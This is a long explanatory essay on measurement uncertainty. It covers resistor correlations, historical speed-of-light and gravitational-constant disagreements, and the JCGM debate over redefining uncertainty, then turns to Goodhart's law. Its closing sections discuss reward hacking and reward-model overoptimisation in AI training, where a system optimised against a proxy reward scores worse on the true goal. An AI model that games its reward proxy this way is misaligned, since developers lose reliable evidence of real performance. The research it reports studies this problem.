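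The GUM's 1000-ohm resistors, all calibrated against one standard, show how strong the effect can be. The laboratory measures each resistor's ratio to the standard, $\alpha_i\approx 1$, and reports $R_i=\alpha_i R_S$, where the standard $R_S$ is uncertain by 0.1 ohms, or 1 part in 10,000. The correlation between any two reported values is

$$r=\left[1+\left(\frac{u(\alpha)}{u(R_S)/R_S}\right)^2\right]^{-1}.$$

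The GUM gives the correlation for three values of $u(\alpha)$, the uncertainty of the comparison. The other two columns follow from the propagation law.

| Uncertainty of comparison (parts per million) | Correlation | Uncertainty of each resistor (ohms) | Uncertainty of the difference between two (ohms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.141 | 0.141 |
| 10 | 0.990 | 0.100 | 0.014 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.100 | 0.001 |

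Better comparisons make the resistors agree more closely, but each value remains uncertain by at least 0.1 ohms. Suppose the standard's certificate is 0.3 ohms too high. Two equal resistors calibrated against it will both come out 0.3 ohms too high, and with the best comparison their values will agree to a few thousandths of an ohm. Calibrating a hundred more resistors would not reveal the error. To find it, the laboratory has to compare the standard with an independent one. It helps for the same reason that some institutes realize the kilogram with balances and others with silicon spheres, because a fault in one method is unlikely to appear in the other.

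Correlation also changes the compatibility test. A laboratory that ignored correlation in the middle row would use 0.142 ohms instead of 0.014 ohms for the uncertainty of the difference, so it would accept discrepancies up to ten times too large.

### The speed of light, 1935 to 1950

Different methods can share an error even without a common standard. Isaac describes four measurements of the speed of light published between 1935 and 1941. They gave 299,774, 299,771, 299,771 and 299,776 kilometres per second, with uncertainties of 6, 15, 10 and 14. Every pair passes the compatibility test comfortably. Birge reviewed the evidence and recommended 299,776, with an uncertainty of 4. Today's value is about 16 kilometres per second higher, or four times Birge's uncertainty. (Today's value is exact by definition, but the people who fixed it chose the number that kept the metre the same length, as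 nearly as they could measure.)

Birge looked back on the affair in 1957. Eight results, from six investigators using four quite different methods, had agreed with one another about twice as well as their stated uncertainties predicted, and all of them were too low. Birge's explanation was that a new apparatus usually gives results far from the accepted value at first. The investigator looks for faults and corrects them until the result is close to the accepted value, and "then he stops!" Each correction may be genuine, but the result is still biased by the faults the investigator would have found by looking longer.

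Isaac credits wartime radar with helping to break the pattern. Engineers located aircraft by timing radio signals, and they needed the speed of light to turn times into distances. Engineers working on the British Oboe system found systematic discrepancies with Birge's value, which largely disappeared when they used 299,787.6. In the United States, Carl Aslakson compared radar distances with distances from ground surveys. After checking the equipment and calculations for other errors, Aslakson calculated that the two sets of distances would agree if the speed was 299,792.4. Mary Jane Camplair, at the Army Map Service, had already analysed the same discrepancy independently, with a result equivalent to 299,792.3. In 1950 Erik Bergstrand measured 299,792.7 by an optical method, with an uncertainty of 0.25.

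### How often do stated uncertainties fail?

Henrion and Fischhoff used their surprise index to show that the same problem occurred beyond the speed of light. They counted a surprise whenever a newer result lay more than 2.3 stated standard deviations from the older one, and this happened much more often than the expected 2% of the time. Grégis plots the recommended values of the Planck constant since 1941. The values converge and their uncertainties shrink, but several times, including in recent decades, the error bars of the old and new values don't overlap.

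*Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models* (Shlyakhter, 1994) extended this work to several hundred quantities in nuclear and particle physics, such as the masses and lifetimes of particles. The analysis used only cases where the newer uncertainty was at most a quarter of the older one, and it excluded results that were off by more than ten standard deviations, most of which were probably blunders. Shlyakhter then fitted a curve to the sizes of the remaining deviations. On that curve, about 19% of the older results are surprises by Henrion and Fischhoff's criterion, and about 10% are off by more than three standard deviations, compared with 0.3% for a normal distribution.

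Experience does not seem to fix this. Shlyakhter found that errors in successive measurements of the free neutron's lifetime got smaller over the years, but not in proportion to the stated uncertainties. Physicists measured the lifetime more accurately but did not get better at estimating their errors. Part of the reason may be that laboratories often based their stated uncertainties on a series of observations under carefully controlled conditions, as Youden (1961) noted in *Systematic errors in physical constants*. Holding the conditions constant hides any error that depends on them.

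### The gravitational constant

By Newton's law, two masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ at a distance $r$ attract each other with a force of $Gm_1m_2/r^2$. The constant $G$ is hard to measure because the attraction between objects that fit in a laboratory is tiny. The values below are in units of $10^{-11}\ \mathrm{m^3\,kg^{-1}\,s^{-2}}$.

*Shades of Dark Uncertainty and Consensus Value for the Newtonian Constant* (Merkatas, Toman and colleagues, 2019) lists 16 measurements of $G$. Their standard deviation is 0.00109, which is 4.2 times the typical stated uncertainty of 0.00026. The two results that disagree most are 6.67260 ± 0.00025, measured in 2010 at JILA, a research institute in Colorado, and 6.67554 ± 0.00016, measured in 2014 at the BIPM. They differ by ten times the standard uncertainty of their difference.

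A common measure of disagreement among $n$ results is the Birge ratio, named after the same Birge:

$$R_B=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_i\frac{(x_i-\bar x)^2}{u_i^2}},$$

where $\bar x$ is the weighted mean. It should be about 1 if the results are independent and the uncertainties are right. For two independent results it is the same as their difference divided by $u_d$, so the rod diameters of 10.00 and 10.07 mm have a Birge ratio of 2.5. The 16 values of $G$ have a ratio of 3.6. Merkatas and colleagues conclude that either the experiments measured different quantities or their uncertainties leave something out. They call the missing part "dark uncertainty", a term from earlier work, because nobody sees it until independent results are side by side.

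CODATA, the committee that recommends values for the constants, handles the conflict by multiplying all the uncertainties by 3.9, which brings every result within two enlarged uncertainties of the mean. Kumar (2026), in *Covariance scaling and a dual-mode torque diagnostic*, notes that the committee kept this factor in its 2022 adjustment. Merkatas and colleagues find that the procedure gives 6.67429 ± 0.00015 for their 16 results. They consider the two-uncertainty requirement too strict, because even among 16 sound results there is a 53% chance that at least one will be off by more than two uncertainties. Their own method assigns more dark uncertainty to the outlying results and gives 6.67408 ± 0.00024. Both procedures give users an interim value, but neither identifies any laboratory's mistake.

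Physicists have found some mistakes in measurements of $G$ by rechecking the experiments, which did not require knowing its true value. A Chinese group published 6.6699 ± 0.0007 in 1999, but had not allowed for the gravity of the air that its large masses displaced or for uneven density in those masses. Correcting for both raised the result to 6.6723, a change of more than three times the original uncertainty. The JILA group had miscalculated two effects of the way its pendulum rotated. Correcting them moved the result by 0.00026 and raised its uncertainty from 0.00014 to 0.00025. The BIPM group had applied one correction twice. Fixing this moved its result slightly further from most of the others, which is reassuring given Birge's story about investigators who stop looking for errors when they reach the accepted value.

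The latest attempt used the BIPM's own torsion balance at NIST in the United States. In this apparatus, the pull of nearby masses twists a thin suspended strip. Schlamminger, Chao and colleagues call the work the first replication of a high-precision measurement of $G$ in *Redetermination of the Gravitational Constant with the BIPM torsion balance at NIST*. According to NIST, Stephan Schlamminger worried about unconsciously steering the result towards the French one, so a colleague subtracted a secret number from the recorded weights of some of the masses and sealed the number in an envelope. Schlamminger nearly opened the envelope in 2022, but realised that he had overlooked an effect of air pressure. He opened it in July 2024, and the result did not match the French one.

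After two more years of analysis, which could no longer be blind, the team published 6.67387 in April 2026. NIST puts this 0.0235% below the French result. Refractor's *10-year experiment reveals why gravity is so hard to measure* gives its uncertainty as 0.00038. If the two experiments were independent, the new value and the BIPM's corrected one would differ by about four times the standard uncertainty of their difference. But they shared a balance, and any constant fault in it should largely cancel in the comparison, as the standard's error did with the resistors. Agreement would therefore have been weak evidence that both were right, while their disagreement is more informative because it points to something that changed between France and the United States.

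The new results also disagree with one another. The team measured the twisting force, or torque, in two ways, first with copper masses and then with sapphire ones. In the "free" mode they let the balance turn and measured the angle, and in the "servo" mode they held it still with an electric force. NIST describes the copper and sapphire results as virtually identical, but Kumar finds that the results from the four combinations of material and mode scatter about 2.9 times as much as their reported uncertainties allow.

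Kumar then compares the two modes. With copper, the free torque was larger by 1.7, 1.4 and 2.0 piconewton-metres (trillionths of a newton-metre) in three arrangements of the masses. With sapphire, it was larger by 2.1. The total torque was about 31,190 piconewton-metres for copper and only 13,980 for sapphire, so if one mode had been wrong by a fixed percentage, the sapphire difference should have been less than half the copper one. A constant offset of about 1.9 piconewton-metres fits the figures much better. This analysis assumes that the uncertainties of the four differences are independent, and it does not show which mode is at fault. But it suggests looking for a small constant torque rather than, for example, an error in the angle scale, and it requires no assumption about the right value of $G$.

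### A true value, or a better measurement?

Perhaps none of this needs a true value. People who do without one and rely on compatibility, as JCGM says some prefer to, can still describe the speed-of-light episode. Physicists abandoned Birge's value because newer measurements had uncertainties up to 16 times smaller, because several techniques agreed on the new figure, and because it reconciled radar distances with surveyed ones. These are good reasons to let the newer results correct the older ones, and recency is not one of them. Shlyakhter's analysis works in the same way. Its "true" neutron lifetime, in Shlyakhter's own quotation marks, is the weighted average of four measurements from 1990.

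Such a substitute cannot reveal an error that the later measurements share. It is also awkward to apply to 1941, when Birge's value for the speed of light was already wrong but no better measurement existed. An opponent of true values can answer that the value *would have* disagreed with a better measurement if somebody had made one. That is true, but "better" now has to apply to measurements that nobody has made. The opponent can explain "better" as having fewer uncontrolled disturbances and surviving more checks. It is simpler to say that a better measurement would have been closer to the speed of light, and a physicist who talks that way will not go wrong in practice.

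Finding mistakes requires assuming that the results concern the same quantity. Otherwise, they could differ without any of them being wrong, just as two people can have different heights. The assumption was false for the oval rod. Merkatas and colleagues leave open the possibility that it is also false for $G$, but physicists are very reluctant to accept this because their theory of gravity has only one such constant. Science News' *A new measurement reveals gravity is still hard to pin down* quotes a physicist named Ross, who thinks it would "completely break physics" if the disagreements reflected nature. Physicists therefore keep looking for faults in the experiments.

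That assumption is enough to show that there is a mistake somewhere, even though nobody knows $G$ and no measurement stands out as the best. For example, whatever the value of $G$ is, at least one of the results from JILA and the BIPM misses it by more than seven times its stated uncertainty.

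## Should uncertainty be redefined as doubt about the value?

At least one of the laboratories that measured $G$ understated its uncertainty. Metrologists agree that this is a failure, but they disagree about what the laboratory understated. The GUM defines uncertainty as a parameter, such as a standard deviation. Since 2021, the JCGM's working group on the GUM has wanted to define it as doubt about the value, which in this case is the laboratory's doubt about the value of $G$.

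The group put this idea into a new introduction to the guide, known as GUM-1. OIML's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023), which reprints GUM-1, defines uncertainty as the "doubt about the true value of the measurand" that remains after measurement, and measurement as a process that produces an estimate of the true value. The 1993 guide defined both terms without mentioning a true value.

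The wording comes from a guide that Possolo wrote for NIST in 2015. In *Measurement uncertainty redefined*, Possolo (2025) credits an earlier version to Stephanie Bell of Britain's National Physical Laboratory, who wrote a beginner's guide to uncertainty in 1999. NIST adopted Possolo's definition, which adds in a second sentence that a probability distribution fully describes the uncertainty. In 2025 the JCGM held a webinar on a slightly different version for the fourth edition of the vocabulary. The JCGM's version defines uncertainty as "doubt about the value of the measurand that remains after making a measurement", with a note explaining that the word "true" is redundant.

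### What is wrong with a parameter?

Possolo was motivated mainly by the chemist Michael Thompson's criticism of the existing definition. Thompson (2012) argued in *What exactly is uncertainty?* that calling uncertainty a parameter was a mistake, and that people had been amending the definition and adding footnotes ever since without solving the problem.

A parameter often leaves out something the user needs. Suppose a chemist estimates that a water sample contains 1 microgram of lead per litre, with a standard uncertainty of 1 microgram. If the chemist's distribution is normal, the 95% interval runs from about −1 to 3, which includes impossible negative concentrations. If the distribution is exponential, highest at zero and falling steadily from there, the shortest 95% interval runs from 0 to 3. Both distributions have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, so a customer who gets only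 those two numbers can't tell which one the chemist used. To fix this, Thompson proposed defining the uncertainty as the distribution itself.

In slides for the webinar, Bich, who convenes the working group on the GUM, also points out that the present definition of uncertainty is confusingly close to that of standard uncertainty. The machinist summarised one state of knowledge about the second steel bar as both a standard uncertainty of 7.2 micrometres and an interval of ±14 micrometres. If uncertainty is a parameter, the bar's length seems to have two uncertainties, whereas if uncertainty is doubt, these are two summaries of the same doubt.

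The other complaint is about properties that are not quantities, such as a person's blood group. In the vocabulary, these are nominal properties, and determining one is an "examination" rather than a measurement. A blood group has no standard deviation, but a technician can be in doubt about whether a sample is type A or type B. Bich (2022), in *The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, WG1*, counts it as an advantage that the new definition extends easily to such cases.

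These are good arguments against "parameter", but they don't favour "doubt" over Thompson's proposal. A distribution can also be summarised in many ways, and it works for blood groups too (say, 95% for type A and 5% for type B). Doubt could, however, cover cases in which nobody can supply sensible probabilities. For such cases, a note in Bich's 2022 version allowed people to express uncertainty as a level of confidence on a ranked scale when numbers were impractical. The 2025 version has no such note. According to one of its notes, a probability distribution can describe uncertainty "fully and quantitatively". If that is right, it is hard to see what doubt includes that Thompson's distribution leaves out.

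### Uncertainty as a state of mind

The main reply is *What is measurement uncertainty?* (Mari, Brown and colleagues, 2025), written by six members of the working group on the vocabulary in a personal capacity. They object to three "radical changes" in GUM-1, including the change of uncertainty from a mathematical entity to a psychological one. They ask whether any metrologist wants to write uncertainty budgets as lists of doubts, "perhaps to be analyzed by a psychologist".

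GUM-1 treats uncertainty as doubt about the value but keeps the usual ways of expressing it, including standard uncertainties and coverage intervals. Bich promises "no impact whatsoever" on laboratory practice, and the machinist's table would keep the same three rows and the same total. The 1993 guide already explained that the word "uncertainty" means doubt. It noted that people use the word both for the doubt and for the numbers that express it, and its formal definition refers to the numbers.

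Mari and colleagues know this history and accept that every Type B evaluation involves judgement. But they think judgement is part of how people evaluate uncertainty, not part of what uncertainty is, and that GUM-1 confuses the two.

That argument is not decisive, because they also hold that "measurement uncertainty" has no true meaning to discover. If the definition is a matter of choice, metrologists can define it as doubt about the value, and the question is whether they would be better off doing so.

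In one respect they would be worse off. Suppose a careless machinist forgets that steel expands and leaves temperature out of the table for the second bar. The remaining rows combine to 2.8 micrometres instead of 7.2. If uncertainty is the doubt left in the machinist's mind, 2.8 micrometres is a perfectly accurate report of it. By the GUM's definition it is a mistake, because lengths well outside that range could *reasonably* be attributed to the bar, whatever this machinist happens to think. (VIM3 has "based on the information used" in place of "reasonably", which arguably excuses the careless machinist as well.)

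Bich says the doubt is based solidly, though not exclusively, on objective data, so he presumably means the doubt of a well-informed person. Adding "reasonable" to the definition would make that explicit.

Another concern, which Possolo discusses, is that the word "doubt" could make people distrust measurements, particularly in laboratory medicine. A patient may well react differently to "our doubt about your result" than to "the uncertainty of your result". That is a reason to word patient reports carefully, but it seems a weak reason to prefer one technical definition to another.

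### Does it help to drop "true"?

Mari and colleagues also object that the new definition moves the doubt from the measured value, which a laboratory knows because it chooses and reports it, to the true value, which the laboratory can only estimate. They read the GUM's phrase about values that could reasonably be attributed to the measurand as referring to measured values, because people can choose which value to attribute but not which value is true.

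They object to the wording in GUM-1. The 2025 version no longer contains the word "true", but according to the note, the drafters left it out as redundant, so its removal does not change the meaning. In the webinar slides, Bich openly refers to "the (true) value", calls it a key element of estimation theory, and adds that people can know it exactly in several cases.

The sentence also makes sense only on this reading. The machinist has no doubt about the measured value, which is written on the report. Any remaining doubt is about how long the bar is. So anyone who objected to the 2023 wording has the same reason to object to the 2025 wording.

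The objection itself is less convincing. If uncertainty is not doubt about the true value, Mari and colleagues need to say what it is doubt about. Their answer, taken from the GUM, is the "validity of the measured value", which they say could mean that the measured value is a true value, that it properly conveys the information from the measurement, or that nobody made a mistake in obtaining and recording it.

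Only the first of these fits the machinist's 7.2 micrometres. Even if the machinist were certain that they had made no mistakes and that the reported length was the best summary of the evidence, they would still be unsure of the bar's length by 7.2 micrometres, mostly because of the thermostat. An opponent of true values would do better to say that the doubt is about whether other careful measurements will agree. Mari and colleagues allow for further interpretations but don't mention this one.

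Their own working group had earlier taken the opposite position. The Belarusian metrology institute, commenting on the first draft of the fourth edition, suggested describing uncertainty as doubt about which measured value to choose. The group rejected the suggestion in JCGM's *Template for comments and convener's observations* (2023), explaining that the doubt relates to a true value of the measurand. French commenters on the same draft noticed that the two working groups interpreted uncertainty differently, depending on whether they accepted true values, and warned that readers would find this hard to follow.

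Mari and colleagues don't deny that true values exist. They want a definition of uncertainty that people can accept whether or not they believe in true values, even if it has to be vague to avoid dividing them. That is a reasonable aim for an international vocabulary, especially since both camps do the same calculation. The JCGM therefore has a reason to keep "the value" out of the definition, even if Bich is right about what uncertainty is.

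### An oval rod and no doubt

The remaining objection is that a definition that mentions *the* value of the measurand seems to apply only if there is exactly one. Dropping the word "true" doesn't change this. Bich insisted in 2022 that the value is unique, and by 2025 he was noting on a slide that its uniqueness is "controversial".

A machinist who knew the oval rod's diameter exactly in every direction would have no doubt about any fact concerning the rod. The proposed definition should then give an uncertainty of zero, if it applies at all. The GUM's definition still gives 5.8 micrometres, because the customer's request for "the diameter" was vague. This is the only one of the three objections for which the two definitions clearly give different numbers.

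Changing "the value" to "the values" would not fix this, since the machinist knows all of those too. A supporter of the new definition could say that the machinist is in doubt about which diameter the customer needs, which is how Willink sees it. But that is doubt about the question the customer is asking, not about the value of anything.

Bich replies that the GUM covers quantities with an "essentially unique" value. If a phenomenon can be represented only by a distribution of values, then under the GUM the measurands are the quantities that describe that distribution. For the rod, these could be the largest and smallest diameters, each of which has one value that a person can be in doubt about. In *Cos'è l'incertezza di misura, dunque?*, an Italian forerunner of the joint reply, Mari (2025) objects that Bich is placing conditions on the object to suit the model, when people should choose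 a model to suit the object.

Both have a point. A more specific measurand will better serve a customer who can say what the rod is for. But many customers can't or won't say, and the laboratory still has to put something on the certificate.

Mari and colleagues overstate how many measurements the new definition excludes. They say it applies only where definitional uncertainty is zero, and so rules out most everyday measurements. But in most of those measurements, the definitional uncertainty is small enough to ignore, as it was with the 50-micrometre instrument. Their objection matters when the definition of the quantity contributes a large part of the uncertainty, and in those cases it is the best of the three objections.

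Their own proposals would avoid the problem. One is to call uncertainty a "mathematical entity" that characterises the dispersion of the values one could reasonably attribute to a measurand after measurement. This covers whole distributions as well as standard deviations, keeps the word "reasonably", and doesn't assume a single value. But it shares a defect that Bich complained of in the existing definition. A standard deviation and an interval are different mathematical entities, so the second steel bar would still have at least two uncertainties. Thompson's version is tidier because it defines the uncertainty as the distribution and treats everything else as a summary of it.

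### The webinar and the vote

The webinar took place on 2 July 2025. BIPM's *Webinar explores future definition of 'measurement uncertainty'* (2025) reports more than 2,000 participants across Zoom, YouTube and LinkedIn. The minutes of the JCGM's January 2026 meeting give about 900, probably because that figure covers only some of these.

According to the minutes, about 450 people answered two questions. Two thirds favoured putting the new definition into the vocabulary, and half said they needed more justification before they could form an opinion. If these are shares of the same 450 people, about 300 were in favour and about 225 wanted more justification, so at least 75 supported the change while saying they could not yet form an opinion on it. JCGM records the suspicion that some respondents were confused by the questions.

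The result is therefore weak evidence of support. The chair had also said that it was a snapshot of opinion and not a formal vote, and half the audience didn't answer. Many members of the working group on the vocabulary felt that the webinar had not presented all sides evenly, and some of them later helped write the reply by Mari and colleagues.

Accounts conflict over what the two working groups had agreed. JCGM's background note for the webinar says that they had reached a consensus on the new definition, and BIPM announced the day after the webinar that the definition would appear in the next draft. The minutes say that the groups agreed on ten related entries but not on "measurement uncertainty", because the vocabulary group doubted that people would accept such a radical change. After the webinar, work on justifying the change further went slowly. The vocabulary group wanted to get its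 draft out, so it kept the old definition by default.

The result is odd, because by then neither side was defending that definition as it stood. Bich thinks "parameter" is ambiguous and too narrow, and Mari and colleagues call it "definitely too narrow". The vocabulary group had already refused in 2023 to drop the word when asked, to stay consistent with the GUM and VIM3.

Members of the JCGM can't reopen the question during the vote. The committee decided to consider editorial comments on the draft but save substantial technical ones for a future edition. An organisation that wants uncertainty to mean doubt has to either accept the vocabulary without that change or reject all of it.

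ISO opened its ballot on 21 April 2026, with a closing date of 14 July. I have not found a result. The JCGM working group on the vocabulary is scheduled to meet from 7 to 11 December 2026, and the full committee next meets on 22 January 2027.

If the members approve the draft, the JCGM will have two definitions of uncertainty. The vocabulary and the 1993 guide will define it as a parameter, and GUM-1 will define it as doubt about a true value. Readers are quite likely to see the GUM-1 definition first. Visitors to the OIML's website downloaded GUM-1 11,241 times in 2025 and the 1993 guide 4,895 times.

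### The compromise on reference values

Error and accuracy were easier to agree on. The draft fourth edition defines both by comparison with a reference value, and treats a true value as one kind of reference value. VIM3 already defined error this way, but its definition of accuracy mentioned a true value. ISO's introduction to the draft explains that people use these terms in several ways, and that the broader definitions leave room for different views of true value.

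| Term | What people compare with a reference value |
|---|---|
| Error | One measured value, by subtraction |
| Accuracy | One measured value, by closeness |
| Trueness | The average of repeated measured values, by closeness |

The 2023 draft of ISO/IEC's vocabulary also redefines true value. The new definition starts from statements such as "the length of this rod is 5.34 m", which equate a property of an object with a number of units. A true value is one that makes the statement true. This definition places truth in a statement about the rod, and whether that statement is true depends partly on how people have defined the length.

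The draft allows a quantity to have one true value or a set of them, depending on the state of the object, how specific the definition is, and how many digits people use. If a machinist states the oval rod's diameter to the nearest tenth of a millimetre, it has one true value, 10.0 mm. To the nearest micrometre, the diameter of the same rod, defined the same way, has 21 true values, from 10.000 to 10.020 mm.

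The 2023 draft's entry on coverage intervals is closer to Bich's view. It refers to a single value, where VIM3 referred to the *set* of true values, and a note adds that some people regard this value as a true value. Mari and colleagues' complaint about measurands with many values would apply to this entry too.

The compromise works well for calibration, since the machinist's instrument is 5 micrometres out on the certified bar whether or not anyone believes in true values. It is less neutral for a measurement of an uncertified bar. In the 2023 draft's note on the accuracy of a single measurement, the reference value is an unknown true value. The definition also permits a later, better measurement as the reference, but until somebody makes one, someone who doesn't use true values can't define the result's error.

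## Do existing definitions of Goodhart failure need a true objective?

Most definitions of Goodhart failure compare a proxy with a true objective, much as the 1993 vocabulary compared a measured value with a true value, but Goodhart's original remark did not. In the early 1970s central banks began setting money supply targets to control inflation. Each bank tended to choose, from several measures of the money supply, the one with the most stable past relationship to incomes, and hence to inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, most severely for the measures the banks had chosen. In *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984, a reprint of the 1975 paper), Goodhart calls Britain's experience after it changed its monetary policy in 1971 "troublesome and at times unhappy".

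At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart joked that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". In a later account, reposted as *Goodhart’s law* (2018), he calls this a throwaway line based on limited observation.

The regularity linked two published series, money and incomes. Suppose incomes had grown 2 percentage points faster than money each year, give or take 1 point, and that margin grew to 4 points after the bank set its target. Anyone with the figures could see that the regularity had collapsed without knowing the true value of any quantity.

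But a correlation can also collapse because a policy succeeds. When a thermostat holds a room at exactly 20 °C, the fuel the boiler burns has no correlation with the room's temperature, because the temperature never varies. Similarly, a central bank that used the money supply to hold inflation at exactly 2% would find no correlation between the two, even though the policy had worked perfectly. To distinguish this case from the one Goodhart saw, somebody has to say what the bank wanted. It wanted low inflation, and statisticians publish inflation figures too, so an ordinary measured value is enough to tell whether the policy failed.

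Marilyn Strathern gave the better-known wording in 1997, that a measure which becomes a target "ceases to be a good measure". This wording already requires an objective, because a measure can only be good or bad as a measure of something.

### A true goal in the formulas

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, describe a regulator who prefers some states of the world to others. A function $G(s)$ gives the value of each state $s$ according to the regulator's "true goal". The regulator doesn't know enough to act on $G$ and instead uses a proxy $M(s)$, accepting only states where $M(s)$ is at least some threshold $c$. A Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation destroys the statistical relationship between $G$ and $M$. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways this can happen, and note that their categories don't match what Goodhart originally discussed.

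In the *regressional* variant, the proxy is the goal plus random noise:

$$M = G + \text{noise}.$$

States with a high $M$ tend to have lucky noise as well as a high $G$, so they are usually less good than they look. In the *extremal* variant, a relationship that held for ordinary states fails for extreme ones. One version is

$$G = \begin{cases} M + x & \text{if } M \le a,\\ M + y & \text{if } M > a.\end{cases}$$

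Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than its makers designed it for. A metrologist would say the gauge is being used outside its calibrated range.

In the *causal* variant, the regulator's own action breaks the relationship. If someone uses a map of wind speeds to choose a site for many windmills, the windmills may slow the wind. In the *adversarial* variant, other people with different goals break it. Manheim and Garrabrant model one form by adding the regulator's proxy to another agent's original goal, $G_A' = G_A + M_R$. An official who pays for dead cobras changes people's goals in this way, and in the story, people bred cobras to collect the money.

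The regressional formula is the equation for measurement error in different notation. It assumes that the regulator's goal gives every state one definite number, on the same scale as the proxy. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also start from the discrepancy between a measure and a true goal. They call Goodhart's law weak if over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, and strong if it is harmful.

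To see how much of this depends on a true scale of understanding, suppose first that there is one, in marks, with a standard deviation of 10 across pupils, and that the test adds independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 5. Pupils who score 20 marks above average will, on average, be 16 above average in understanding, because $10^2/(10^2+5^2) = 0.8$. The ministry can find this 0.8 without observing anyone's true understanding. If it gives the pupils a second test with the same average and independent noise, those who scored 20 above average on the first will average 16 above on the second.

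Someone who doesn't believe in true understanding can treat the 16 as a fact about two tests, provided the noise in the tests is independent. If the same pupils are lucky by the same amounts on both tests, they will average 20 above on the second test too, and the effect will be invisible. The resistors that shared a standard had the same problem.

Manheim and Garrabrant themselves give an example with no true goal. Two tests are correlated, a teacher trains pupils in general test-taking skills, and the correlation falls. They add that the pupils may be no worse off, so the example, like Goodhart's remark, describes the collapse of a statistical relationship without showing that the collapse is a failure.

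### Opposite rankings

A definition that uses only rankings avoids the need for a common scale. It comes from reinforcement learning, a way of training an AI system by giving it numerical rewards for what it does. The system's rule for choosing actions is its policy, $\pi$, and $J(\pi)$ is the total reward that the policy earns on average. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions *hackable* if there are two available policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, for which

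$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values each clean room at 1. If the owner rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic earns more than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less to the owner. If the owner rewards the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal is possible, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't.

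That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Always cleaning the kitchen earns nothing and is worth 1, whereas cleaning the attic half the time and otherwise doing nothing earns 0.5 on average but is worth only 0.5. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a system can choose its actions with any probabilities, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. Less trivial exceptions exist for a finite list of policies, though *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem that establishes them by adding a condition on how the policies must differ.

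The formula doesn't mark either reward as true, so swapping $J_1$ and $J_2$ leaves the definition unchanged. Skalse and colleagues find this counter-intuitive, since they began with a proxy and a true reward. The symmetry is an advantage for someone who doubts that there is a true objective. A calculation test and a proof test are hackable with respect to each other if some change in teaching raises the average score on one and lowers it on the other, and nobody has to decide which test measures "real" understanding. The definition resembles metrological compatibility in this respect, but it has no tolerance, so even the smallest reversal counts.

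The symmetry also makes the definition too broad to describe a failure. Skalse and colleagues point out that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change. If it could, a policy that did so and left the dishes dirty would be worth far more than one that cleaned them, so the dishwashing reward would count as hackable, though this is no cause for concern. They suggest ignoring reversals in which the two policies' *true* rewards differ by less than some amount $\varepsilon$, but applying this rule requires deciding which reward is the true one.

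Other definitions start by designating one reward as the true one. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates a definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, which applies only to proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, such as the system's behaviour before training. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. This is closer to what people mean by failure, because training has made things worse. But the definition can't be applied without a true reward or a stand-in for one.

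### A gold model in place of people

The clearest example of a stand-in comes from an experiment at OpenAI. Developers of language models often ask people which of two answers they prefer, then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those choices. The reward model's score is a proxy for human judgement, and the developers optimise the language model to raise it. Finding out when this goes wrong would require many more human judgements, which are expensive.

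Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced the people with another model. This "gold" reward model, which had 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), was the reference evaluator, meaning that its scores were the standard for judging the proxy. It compared pairs of answers and always chose the one it scored higher. Of 100,000 such comparisons, they kept 10,000 for checking and used up to 90,000 to train proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded both the proxy score and the gold score.

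They optimised in two ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers to a question and the one with the highest proxy score wins. The alternative was reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself. In both cases they measured how far the answers had moved from the original model's by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n this is

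$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

so $n = 1000$ gives about 5.9 (in units called nats). With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, and the gold score set to zero at the start, the curves that fitted the gold score were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d).$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy and on the method. In the best-of-n curve, the gold score rises until $d = \alpha/2\beta$, then falls, returning to zero at $d = \alpha/\beta$. It falls rather slowly as $n$ increases. If the peak for some proxy comes at $n = 1000$, where $d$ is 2.43, then at $n = 60{,}000$, where $d$ is 3.16, the formula gives a gold score of 91% of the peak. The score wouldn't return to zero until $n$ was about 50 billion.

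Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to $n = 1000$ and only then tested it up to 60,000, so its fit is stronger evidence for the formula than a curve drawn through known points would be. Larger proxies gave higher peak gold scores, and proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

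They also connected the curves to Manheim and Garrabrant's variants. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the expected gold score would always rise with the proxy score, though more slowly. The gold score fell instead, so such noise can't fully explain the result. They attribute the fall mainly to the extremal variant, and thought their models were too weak for the adversarial one.

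### Later work on over-optimisation

The pattern has held up since 2022 with larger models and other kinds of proxy. Gao and colleagues had found no neat rule for how the amount of training data affects the result. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. With $M$ now the number of comparisons and $K$ a limit on the KL divergence, they derive a gain that grows roughly as

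$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\,K)}.$$

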